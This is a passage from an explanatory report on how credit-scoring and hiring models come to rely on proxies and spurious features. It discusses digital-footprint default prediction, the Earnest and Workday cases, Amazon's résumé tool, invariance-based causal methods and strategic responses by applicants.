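Someone therefore has to decide which concepts are irrelevant, using knowledge from outside the model. A legal or moral objection may be enough to rule out race in hiring, but other cases depend on what the model is for. Marks and colleagues treat gender as irrelevant to profession, and changing the pronouns in a nurse's biography would not change the nurse's job. However, gender may well affect which careers people enter, so a classifier's dependence on it is not clearly spurious in the causal sense. Marks and colleagues still had a good reason to remove that dependence, because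 they wanted a classifier that recognised professions rather than stereotypes.

A lender would also have to decide how much to erase. Suppose income affects repayment but the wealth of an applicant's district does not, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The model represents each as a separate number, measured in standard deviations from the average. Setting the district's number to its average stops the score from depending on the district and leaves income intact. But some information about the district's wealth remains, because one could still estimate it from income.

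If the lender removes every correlation with district wealth, what remains of income is income minus 0.8 times district wealth. This keeps only 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the variance in income, so the lender loses most of a legitimate predictor. The score also depends on the district again. Of two applicants with the same income, the one from the wealthier district gets the lower score, although the district doesn't affect whether either of them repays.

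## Records of deployed credit and hiring systems

Records of what happened to real people can provide some information that a model's internals don't contain. A lender that knows which customers repaid their loans can check which features were correlated with repayment. Employers rarely have such good data, and most of what the public knows about their hiring systems comes from lawsuits and news reports.

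### Predicting default from an online purchase

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sends its goods with an invoice that the customer has 14 days to pay, so every sale is a small short-term loan. Berg and colleagues count a sale as a default if the customer still hasn't paid after three reminders and the shop passes the claim to a debt collection agency, which happens on average about three and a half months after the order.

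For orders above €100, the shop obtains a score from a credit bureau, which takes account of debts, past payments and similar data. The shop also records ten traces that people leave just by visiting the site and registering. Berg and colleagues call these the digital footprint. A bureau score was available for 254,808 of the purchases, and 0.94% of these ended in default. The rate varied widely with the traces:

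| Trace | Share that ended in default | What it may stand in for |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop 0.74%, tablet 0.91%, mobile phone 2.14% | Income |
| Operating system | iOS (Apple) 1.07%, Android 1.79% | Income, perhaps character |
| Email provider | T-Online 0.51%, Hotmail 1.45%, Yahoo 1.96% | Income |
| Route to the shop | Link from another site, such as a price comparison, 0.64%; direct 0.84%; paid advertisement 1.11% | Self-control |
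| Time of purchase | Midnight to 6 a.m. 1.97% | Self-control |
| Typing error in the email address | 5.09% | Concern for reputation |

Customers who typed their name and address entirely in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as those who used capitals. Customers whose email address included their own name were 30% less likely to default than the rest. Combining two details separated customers further, with a default rate of 0.36% for Mac users with a T-Online email address and 4.30% for Android users with a Yahoo one.

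Berg and colleagues compared the footprint with the bureau score using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as a greater risk than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Guessing gives 50%. The bureau score had an AUC of 68.3%, the footprint 69.6%, and the two together 73.6%. On customers whose data weren't used to fit the model, the footprint's AUC was 68.8%, only 0.5 percentage points above the bureau score's. In the journal version, Berg and colleagues (2020) say only that the footprint variables "match" the bureau score.

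The combination did better because the two predictions had a correlation of only about 10%. The footprint also predicted default among customers with too little credit history to have a bureau score. Their default rate was 2.5%, and the footprint's AUC was 72.2%, or 68.3% on customers not used to fit the model.

None of these traces comes close to identifying defaulters. Even among customers who mistyped their email address, about 95% paid.

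### Income, character and the phone itself

Berg and colleagues link the digital footprint to income partly through research by Bertrand and Kamenica, who found that owning an iOS device is one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of American incomes. T-Online email addresses come with a relatively expensive internet package. Berg and colleagues accept that one trace may reflect several characteristics, and they did not try to separate them. Adding age, region and month to the model hardly changed the weights on the footprint, so the footprint is not simply a substitute for those variables.

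Income could explain the whole gap in default rates between iOS and Android customers. Suppose high-income customers default at a rate of 0.5% and everyone else at 2%, whatever phone they use. If 62% of iOS customers and 14% of Android customers have high incomes, the default rates will be 1.07% and 1.79%, matching the shop's records. Giving an Android customer an iPhone would then lower the model's estimate of their default risk without changing the risk itself.

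As in the earlier example of income and phone price, the records alone cannot rule out that the phone itself matters, perhaps because iPhones have a better banking app. Data on income would help, because a gap caused only by income would disappear among people with the same income. If part of the gap remained, it could still come from another unrecorded difference, such as carefulness.

One result from Berg and colleagues suggests that the digital footprint reflects a lasting characteristic of customers rather than a quirk of how they pay this shop. Among customers who came back, typically more than a year later, the footprint predicted how their bureau scores had changed. When the footprint had put a customer's default risk one percentage point above the bureau's estimate, the customer's score later fell by about 0.28 points on a scale of 0 to 100, after adjustment for the original score.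 A banking app that helped people pay all their bills could conceivably produce the same result.

Some of the other traces may well be causes of default. Berg and colleagues suggest that advertisements shown repeatedly can tempt people to buy things they can't afford. If so, a model that lowers the scores of customers who arrive through an advertisement is responding to a cause of default. Making people wait until the afternoon to confirm a midnight order might also prevent some defaults. A mistyped email address could have a small effect, since the first reminder goes out only by email. But later reminders also go by post, so missed emails can hardly explain a default rate five times the average.

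Customers might start changing these traces if they knew lenders used them. Using capital letters is free, while a new phone is expensive. Berg and colleagues point out that a trace loses its value to the lender once risky customers can copy it from safe customers for free. A trace that caused repayment would keep its value, because customers who changed it would become safer.

The default rates cover only customers whom the shop allowed to pay later. The shop rejected anyone whose predicted default rate, based on both the footprint and the bureau score, was above 10%. An Android user with a Yahoo address therefore needed better values on other predictors to be approved. The gaps among all applicants could well be larger than those in the table.

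### A college's default rate

In July 2025, Massachusetts settled a case against Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how Earnest scored people who applied to refinance, with higher scores bringing better loan terms. Until 13 September 2017, the score included the cohort default rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan defaults associated with each college.

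The attorney general alleged that the cohort default rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised, both in approvals and in loan terms. Lawyers call this disparate impact, which means that a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In this report's terms, the allegation is that the cohort default rate was a protected-group proxy.

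Earnest's staff chose the variables and weights by hand, expecting them to predict default. The model's dependence on the cohort default rate therefore came from their guess, not from training. The settlement gives no figures on how well that rate predicted default or how much approval rates differed between groups.

Whether the dependence was spurious depends on which feature we mean, the college or its cohort default rate. The college an applicant attended may affect their earnings, and so their ability to repay. But if other former students of the college began to repay their loans, its cohort default rate would fall and the applicant's score would rise, with no change in the applicant's own finances.

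The attorney general made several other allegations. Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Until 2018, its underwriters could overrule the model without a written policy on when to do so, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. Until June 2023, the company automatically rejected anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident (green card holder).

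Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. It agreed to pay $2.5 million and to keep both the cohort default rate and a ranking of schools out of its models. It also agreed to stop the automatic rejections, test its models every year, and send the attorney general regular compliance reports. For each application, Earnest must now keep the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, and the repayment history of any loan it made. With those records, the company could at least check whether a variable predicts default among its own borrowers.

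The case also involved the reasons Earnest gave rejected applicants. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its accompanying rules, Regulation B, require a lender to tell rejected applicants the specific reasons. Earnest's employees had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu, which at various times left out educational variables that the models used. According to the attorney general, employees whose real reason was missing chose another one. Later, a program generated the reasons, but it sometimes produced none, and an employee then had to work out why the model had rejected the applicant without being able to see how the model had reached its result.

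An applicant could therefore have received an incorrect explanation of how the model reached its decision. Even a correct notice would have explained only the decision, since the law does not require the lender to show that the factors it names affect repayment.

### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known example in hiring is a tool that Amazon began to build in 2014. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that it rated job candidates from one to five stars. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. Goodman, in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writes that it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a sports team, and those of graduates of certain women's colleges.

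Deleting "women's" from a résumé does not change how well the applicant writes software, so for job performance this dependence looks clearly spurious. The evidence that it existed is limited for such a well-known case. Dastin's account came from five people familiar with the project, and later articles mostly repeat it. These accounts establish that insiders saw a problem, but include no measurement of how much the word lowered a score or how often it changed the result.

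The accounts also differ on what the tool learned from. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) mentions résumés submitted to the company over ten years, most of them by men. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* refers to a decade of hiring data that showed a tendency to hire men. A tool trained on submitted résumés could favour men merely because it favoured résumés similar to the most common ones in its training data, while a tool trained on hiring data would have copied recruiters' choices.

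The tool also had problems besides gender bias. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters story carried by Arab News, reports that the technology was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down.

### Jared and lacrosse

According to *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, one résumé-screening tool ranked being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the two most important factors for job performance. The labour law blog OnLabor tells the same story. This story is even less well documented than the previous one and is best read as an illustration, because neither account identifies the tool or lets readers check how many employees were in the data or how the tool measured success.

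What it illustrates is plausible enough. Suppose an employer has records of 200 employees and rates 50 of them as top performers. Three of the 200 are called Jared. If names have nothing to do with performance, the chance that all three Jareds are among the top 50 is

(50 × 49 × 48) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 1.5%.

Résumés list many features, such as sports, schools, hobbies and former employers. If hiring software checks 1,000 features that are each shared by three employees, about 15 of them will pick out only top performers by luck, even though this seems unlikely for any one feature.

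OnLabor instead interprets the result as a preference for affluent applicants, with the name and the sport as proxies for a privileged background. That background might have helped people do well at the firm or get good ratings from its managers. Under either explanation, changing someone's name to Jared would not improve their work. But a coincidence would probably disappear among the next 200 employees, while a proxy for background could keep predicting ratings for years.

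### When the label is a past decision

A lender's training data record whether people repaid. The lender has to choose what counts as a default, but the choice may matter little. In the study by Berg and colleagues, a collection agency eventually recovered about 40% of the unpaid claims in full, and not counting these as defaults barely changed the relative value of the footprint and the bureau score. A more serious problem is that the lender has no repayment records for applicants it rejected.

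Employers often have no comparable outcome, so they train models on what recruiters decided. Suppose an employer's recruiters like graduates of a particular college, which has no effect on how well people do the job:

| Applicants | Share the recruiters hired | Share who would do the job well |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, favoured college | 60% | 80% |
| Skilled, other college | 40% | 80% |
| Less skilled, favoured college | 30% | 40% |
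| Less skilled, other college | 10% | 40% |

A model trained on the second column learns to add 20 percentage points for the favoured college. If the employer could train it on the third column, it would add nothing for the college.

In this example, the college is a cause of the recorded label. If a rejected applicant had gone to the favoured college, the recruiters would have been more likely to hire that person. The model's dependence on college is therefore genuine if the target is the recruiters' decision but spurious if the target is job performance. Employers want good workers, but the model is trained only on the recruiters' decisions.

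The mistake is hard to notice because intervening on the feature in the world changes the label. In the earlier examples of spurious dependence, the label would have stayed the same, which would have exposed the problem. The model will also predict new decisions by the same recruiters well. For example, a model trained on the callbacks in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment would predict callbacks better if it used names, because the names affected employers' decisions.

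Employers can train a model on performance reviews instead of past hiring decisions, but managers write those reviews, and a manager who likes the same college as the recruiters may rate its graduates higher. Sales figures and length of employment depend less on opinion, but they exist only for people who were hired, just as repayment records exist only for people who received loans.

According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest designed its model for new student loans, in part or in whole, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, a model could have kept reproducing the effects of the cohort default rate even after Earnest removed that variable, by using any other feature that was correlated with it in the earlier decisions.

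### Disparities without a known cause

Records of a deployed system can reveal a disparity without revealing its cause. Stanford (2026) describes a study of real hiring algorithms in which researchers found racially biased results for many job applications. They do not yet know why. The algorithms came from Pymetrics, whose software, according to Fortune (2026), screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance, processing speed and altruism. In its own earlier analysis, the company had found no disparities large enough to attract legal scrutiny.

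The scores may depend on something irrelevant to the job, such as familiarity with games of that sort, or on a trait that affects performance and is unevenly distributed between the groups in the applicant pool. Scores listed by race look the same in both cases. Telling the two apart would take evidence on what changes a person's score and on how people with different scores perform once hired, including some whom the algorithm would have rejected.

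### Mobley v. Workday

A California lawsuit against Workday may eventually produce better records. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's software, many of them to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools and was turned down every time, sometimes within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

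According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Mobley argues in his complaint that software could infer his race from his historically Black college, his age from his graduation year, and his disability from personality tests.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) discusses two of Workday's tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, compares them, and gives the employer a result such as "strong", "fair" or "low". Workday Assessment Connector is more relevant to the problem of past decisions. Mobley alleges that when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group, this tool learns to recommend fewer of them, and that its algorithms learn only from the employer's current staff.

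Workday disputes this. It told the court, without offering evidence at that stage, that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it said its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asked for, and that it does not train them to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, a qualification such as a college degree could act as a proxy for a protected group.

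The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate but let the case continue on the basis of disparate impact. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The test at that point was roughly whether the allegations were plausible, so her ruling was not a finding that the tools discriminate.

On 22 June 2026, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from that state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July, she refused Workday an immediate appeal against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs asked in September to turn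 the case into a class action that would also cover race, sex and disability.

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday opposed the class action and asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of them, that employers make the decisions, that the data contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. As of early December 2026, no court has decided whether the software disadvantaged anyone.

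A long run of rejections is weak evidence about the software. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or fewer than 8 for every 100 applications. If decisions were independent, someone with a 2% chance at each job would have a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. Quick rejections suggest automation, but either a trained model or a simple rule set by the employer could produce them.

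One of Workday's arguments has a similar weakness. The company says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But if a feature cut an applicant's chance of an offer from 4% to 2%, the applicant's failure rate would rise only from 96% to 98%, which would be hard for the applicant to notice. The two sets of employers may also differ in which jobs they offer and how many people apply.

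The records would be much more useful if an employer had shown recruiters the tool's results for only a random half of its applications. Researchers could then compare the two halves to see whether the tool changed who got interviews, and for which groups. They could tell whether the rejected applicants would have done the job worse only if the employer had hired some of them anyway.

Plaintiffs bringing a disparate impact claim must first identify a particular practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. Job performance normally becomes relevant later, when the defendant tries to justify the practice.

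### Retreat from disparate impact at the federal level

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop enforcing the law on the basis of disparate impact. These include the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination. Fisher Phillips expected far fewer government investigations of algorithms as a result, but noted that the order does not affect private lawsuits such as Mobley's. The rulings of June and July 2026 fit that reading, since the case has continued under both federal and state law.

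The immediate loss may have been modest for hiring software. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI, although it had filed a brief supporting Mobley. In lending, Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* presents the Earnest settlement as an example of states acting while the federal government withdraws.

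The change also affects what the public can learn about these systems. The details of Earnest's scoring became public because a state attorney general could demand documents, and the details of Workday's tools became public because a judge allowed the plaintiffs to demand them too. With fewer federal investigations, more of the evidence will have to come from states, private plaintiffs and researchers who persuade companies to share data.

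## Tests in new populations and periods

A lender with branches in several regions can compare them for evidence that records from a single region cannot provide. If high debts lead to missed payments for the same reasons everywhere, people with the same debts and the same values of every other cause should repay at the same rate in each region, even if the regions differ in wealth or house prices. The relation between address and repayment need not be the same in each region, because it depends on how family wealth affects where people live. That could change if a city built cheap flats in its richest districts. If a feature's relation to the target varies between environments, we have some reason to suspect that the feature is a proxy.

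According to *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), the target's distribution, given all of its direct causes, stays the same across environments as long as they differ only through interventions on variables other than the target. That distribution may change if the data leave out a direct cause, if a hidden variable affects both the target and one of its causes, or if something acts on the target itself, such as a law that lets borrowers in one region skip payments.

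### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned this reasoning into a way of searching for causes. The method needs to know which environment each record came from, but not what made the environments differ:

1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, fit a regression and test whether the same weights fit every environment, with the same distribution of errors.
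3. Keep the sets that pass.
4. Report a feature as a cause only if it appears in every set that passed.

The complete set of direct causes should pass, so any feature that all the passing sets share must belong to it.

Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments that switched off genes. The activity of one gene varied more in these experiments than in ordinary cells, so the empty set failed. After they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only the second gene passed.

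The last step makes the method cautious. If a lender's regions are very similar, even the empty set may pass, and the method then reports no causes. The search is also slow, since each extra feature doubles the number of sets. A faster method may not exist for every case. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that, even with two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial linear predictor is invariant. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always decide this in polynomial time.

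### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization*, the 2019 work that introduced the coloured digits, has an example in which invariant causal prediction is too strict. A cause X₁ affects the target Y, which in turn affects X₂:

X₁ = e₁, Y = X₁ + n, X₂ = Y + e₂

The variance of e₂ is always 1. The variances of e₁ and n are both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other. Least squares gives these weights:

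| Features used | Weights, variance 10 | Weights, variance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments. Invariant causal prediction would reject that regression too, because its errors vary more in the second environment. Invariant risk minimization requires only that the same predictor be the best in every environment. It also learns features from raw data such as pixels, instead of choosing them from a list.

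In its practical form, the method trains a model to minimise the sum, over all environments, of

R + λ·g²,

where R is the model's average error in that environment and g is the rate at which R would change if we multiplied all the model's outputs by a number slightly above 1. If g is not zero, the outputs are systematically too large or too small for that environment. A larger λ makes training put more weight on avoiding this and less on accuracy.

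The method worked fairly well on the coloured digits, but Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that it can fail even with unlimited data from each environment. In their linear setting, it needs more environments than unstable features, so a lender with twelve unstable features would need at least thirteen regions. With fewer regions, some model that uses only unstable features will have a lower training error than the best model that uses only stable ones.

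For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is a model that nearly minimises the method's objective and makes almost the same predictions as the ideal model on training data, but behaves like an ordinary model on sufficiently different data. If the unstable correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. They do not show that training would necessarily find this model. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that when several predictors are invariant, the one that performs best in the training environments may still perform poorly in new ones.

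Requiring invariance can also make predictions much less accurate. In the example above, a model with the first environment's weights on both features has an average squared error of 0.91 in that environment, compared with 10 for a model that uses only the cause. In the second environment, the same weights give an error of 0.99, compared with 20. The model that depends on X₂ fails the test of invariance but predicts far better in both environments. If someone set X₂ to zero for everybody in the first environment, however, that model would do worse, with an error of 18.3 compared with 10 for the model that uses only the cause.

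### How much a proxy can change before it does harm

In the earlier example, income and phone price each reflect an applicant's financial stability with an error of variance 1, and the model gives each a weight of 1/3. The average squared error, excluding the part of repayment that no feature can predict, is 1/3 with both features and 1/2 with income alone.

Suppose the lender expands into a country where phone companies hand out expensive phones with cheap contracts. Phone prices vary as much as before (a variance of 2) but no longer have any connection to stability. The old model now has an error of

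(1 − 1/3)² + 1/9 + 2/9 = 7/9,

where the three terms come from stability, the error in recorded income and the phone price. The model that uses only income still has an error of 1/2.

More often, the connection would weaken without disappearing. If the phone price becomes r times stability plus enough independent noise to keep its variance at 2, the error is

(1 − 1/3 − r/3)² + 1/9 + (2 − r²)/9 = (7 − 4r)/9.

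This is below 1/2 when r is above 0.625. The proxy can therefore lose more than a third of its connection to stability and still improve predictions. If the connection reverses and r falls below −0.5, the model does worse than giving every applicant the average score.

The income records could deteriorate instead, perhaps because many people in the new country are paid in cash. If recorded income loses all connection to stability but the phone price remains as closely connected as before, the error is again 7/9 with both features, but 3/2 with income alone. Depending on two imperfect features protects the lender against a change in either. Pichler and Hartig speculate that random forests may similarly make more stable predictions by spreading a cause's effect over correlated features.

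### Sixteen prediction tasks

Whether restricting a model to causes helps in practice depends on how real environments differ. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether it helps on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. None involved loan repayment or hiring decisions, though some involved predicting income, unemployment or poverty. They trained models on people from some environments, then measured accuracy on other people from those environments and on people from an environment left out of training.

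They classified the features using published research, information from government institutions and the advice of a medical practitioner. The table shows their rules, with examples from the task of predicting who has diabetes:

| Group | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking |
| Arguably causal | Causal features, plus any that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them | Obesity, diet |
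| Anti-causal | The target almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease |

Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, they classed 4 as causal, 17 as arguably causal (including those 4) and 6 as anti-causal.

In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy in both old and new environments, although some differences were within the margin of error. Restricting models to causal features did not make them more stable. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in the new environment for models with all features than for models with only causal ones. The causal models did better on this measure only for hospital mortality, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

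Five of the tasks had anti-causal features. In all five, adding these to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new environment, even though anti-causal features alone did extremely badly there in two of the tasks.

On the eight tasks with enough environments, invariant risk minimization and four related methods, all designed to find invariant relations, never outperformed ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction, which has the same aim, identified causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

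They also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none did significantly better than the full set, and the few exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. On that task, models predicted better in the new environment without the feature that recorded which skill, such as rounding, the question tested. The skill surely affects whether students answer correctly, so here including a genuine cause made predictions less reliable in the new environment.

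The causal group was often very small, so the main comparison is partly between a few features and many. Reddy and colleagues report results for all three sets of features on several of the same datasets. In new environments, a method based on decision trees had an average accuracy of 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all of the gain came from features that may well be causes. A neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%). These results are good evidence against limiting a model to the few features whose causal role is beyond doubt, but weaker evidence that adding features that are clearly not causes helps.

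### Why using every feature can win

The lending example suggests that the available causes are incomplete or badly measured, that other features compensate for this, and that the new environment is similar enough for those features to keep compensating. Reddy and colleagues emphasise the missing causes. In the task of predicting who receives food stamps, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who gets the benefit, so even the relation between income and food stamps can differ between states.

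A simpler possibility, which Nastl and Hardt suggest, is that two environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with the same recorded features have the same chance of repaying in both, the best predictor in one environment is also the best in the other, whether or not the features it uses cause repayment.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) replied to the study by re-examining three tasks in which causal models had done especially badly. Many features labelled as causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between environments. For many of the other features, this relation changed little or not at all. Either some labels were wrong, or hidden variables affected both the features and the target.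 In both cases, the data did not meet the conditions under which causal relations should be stable.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case that favours the causal model:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the cause, r is a list of other features, b holds their weights, and the noise has variance 1. In the training data, s = 1. Suppose that x and r are independent with mean zero, and that b·r has variance v. If s stays at 1 in the new environment, the error is 1 with all features and 1 + v with x alone. If s changes to −1, the error with all features rises to 1 + 4v, while the error with x alone stays at 1 + v. The paper calls the features in r non-causal, but r helps determine y in this equation. The simulation therefore shows the danger of relying on any relation that reverses, whether causal or not.

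The two groups agree on much of this. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings contradict the idea that typical datasets meet the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself. They argue that supporters of causal methods now have to provide real datasets on which those methods do better, and suggest candidates such as predicting hospital deaths before and after a change in the hospital's record system. A later version of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) used Nastl and Hardt's labels to test a method that looks for invariant rules. Compared with an ordinary version of the method, it tended to keep finding causal features as its models grew, but its predictions were slightly less accurate. Looking for invariance may therefore help identify causes even where it does not improve prediction.

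### A few cases from the new environment

Lenders that enter a new region can soon check their models against a few local loans. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues studied how many such cases it takes to benefit from causal knowledge.

In their main example, a disease has two causes and two symptoms. Both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t in the new population, measured in standard deviations of each variable's own noise. The relation between the disease and the other symptom stays the same. A model trained on the old population has these errors in the new one:

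| Features used | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| Everything | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Of the three models, the one that uses every input performs best until t reaches about 1.2. After that, the one that uses the causes and the stable symptom performs best. The model that uses only the causes is never the best.

Suppose the researchers had data from two earlier populations that differed only in the first cause. Invariant causal prediction would then return only that cause. The error of a model that used only that cause would grow without limit as t increased, because the second cause also shifts in the new population.

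Kostin and colleagues propose keeping several candidate models and using cases from the new population to choose between them. The number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidates, and they prove that no method can choose reliably with far fewer. In simulations of the disease example, four cases were enough to reject bad models when the shift was large. When the shift was moderate, four were too few, and eight gave much better results.

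The same rule applies to the lender choosing between a model with both features and one with income alone. If the phone price has lost all connection to stability, the models' errors differ by 7/9 − 1/2, or about 0.28. If it keeps 60% of the connection, they differ by about 0.011, so the lender needs roughly 25 times as many local loans to identify the better model, though choosing wrongly also matters much less. Large shifts are the easiest to detect, and they are also where causal knowledge helps most, but the lender still has to wait to see whether its first customers repay.

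When Kostin and colleagues used real data to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, no set of genes passed the test of invariance, probably because many unrecorded variables affected all the genes. So they had to start with all 512 possible sets as candidates.

### Whether a stable proxy is a fault

If phone prices have predicted repayment equally well in every region and year in the lender's records, the lender has a reason to keep using them, because they help it tell who will repay. Removing them would raise the error from 1/3 to 1/2, so the lender would refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who would not. Doctors likewise diagnose illnesses from symptoms, which are effects of the illness. Machlanski and colleagues point out that using only causes for diagnosis would throw away important information.

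The case against relying on a non-causal model is strongest when somebody acts on it. Peters and colleagues warn that such a model's predictions can be very wrong once people intervene on its features. If the lender advised rejected applicants to buy better phones, those who did would get higher scores without becoming more likely to repay. Applicants might also buy better phones without this advice, and *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Günlük and colleagues, 2026) studies how banks can anticipate such changes. In either case, the lender's use of the model could destroy a relation between phones and repayment that had been stable for years.

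A stable proxy is also misleading as an explanation. An official who reads that phone prices matter in every region could easily conclude that phones affect repayment, when the consistency may only mean that stable people buy expensive phones everywhere.

Relying on a stable proxy is not a fault if the lender only wants to predict defaults and keeps checking that the relation holds. It is a serious fault when the model is used to advise applicants or design policies to reduce defaults, however accurate its scores are. Accurate scores also do not show that using the feature is fair or legal, since a stable proxy for family wealth may also be a proxy for membership in a protected group.

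### Passing and failing

A feature can pass a test of stability without being a cause. The stable symptom in the example by Kostin and colleagues passes because the disease produces it in the same way in both populations. Address would also pass if family wealth affected both address and repayment in the same way in every region. If the regions hardly differ, almost any feature will pass, and if the samples are small, the test may miss real differences. More environments make a pass more informative, but only if they differ in ways that would change how a proxy relates to the outcome.

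A feature can also fail such a test without being spurious. Suppose one of the lender's branches checks payslips and another accepts the income applicants report. In the earlier calculation, more accurate records raised the weight on income from 1/3 to 2/3. The relation between recorded income and repayment would therefore differ between the branches, even if financial stability affected repayment identically at both.

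The effect of a cause may also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. They also mention the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's argument that causal regularities often hold more narrowly than people assume. A model that predicted outcomes from class size would fail a comparison between the two states, even though smaller classes did help pupils in Tennessee.

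## Field evidence: changing the feature and watching the outcome

Comparisons between regions rely on existing differences. A more direct test is to change a feature for randomly chosen people and measure both the score and the target. For example, a housing charity could hold a lottery for flats outside the lender's low-scoring district. Winners and losers would have similar family wealth on average. If the winners got higher scores but repaid no more often, the model's dependence on address would be spurious. The charity would have to keep the winners' rent unchanged, because cheaper rent could help them repay.

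### Improvement and gaming

People often change a feature to get a better score. Researchers call this improvement if it also improves the outcome the score is meant to predict, and gaming if it changes only the score. Paying off debt is improvement if it makes an applicant more likely to repay a new loan. Sitting in front of a fake bookshelf for a video interview is gaming.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a decision rule f brings about as

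I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where Y is the target. This is the average effect on the target of exposing people to the rule. A lender could estimate it by announcing its rule to a random half of its future applicants and comparing how the two halves repay.

Intuition is a poor guide to the sign of I(f). Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, although one might expect it to. They also describe a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it may encourage only gaming if good programmers simply contribute more.

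Even a rule that uses no causes can lead to improvement. Suppose programming practice X affects skill Y, skill affects contributions Z, and the score is equal to Z. A person can raise X by a and Z by b at a cost of

½(1.25a² − ab + b²).

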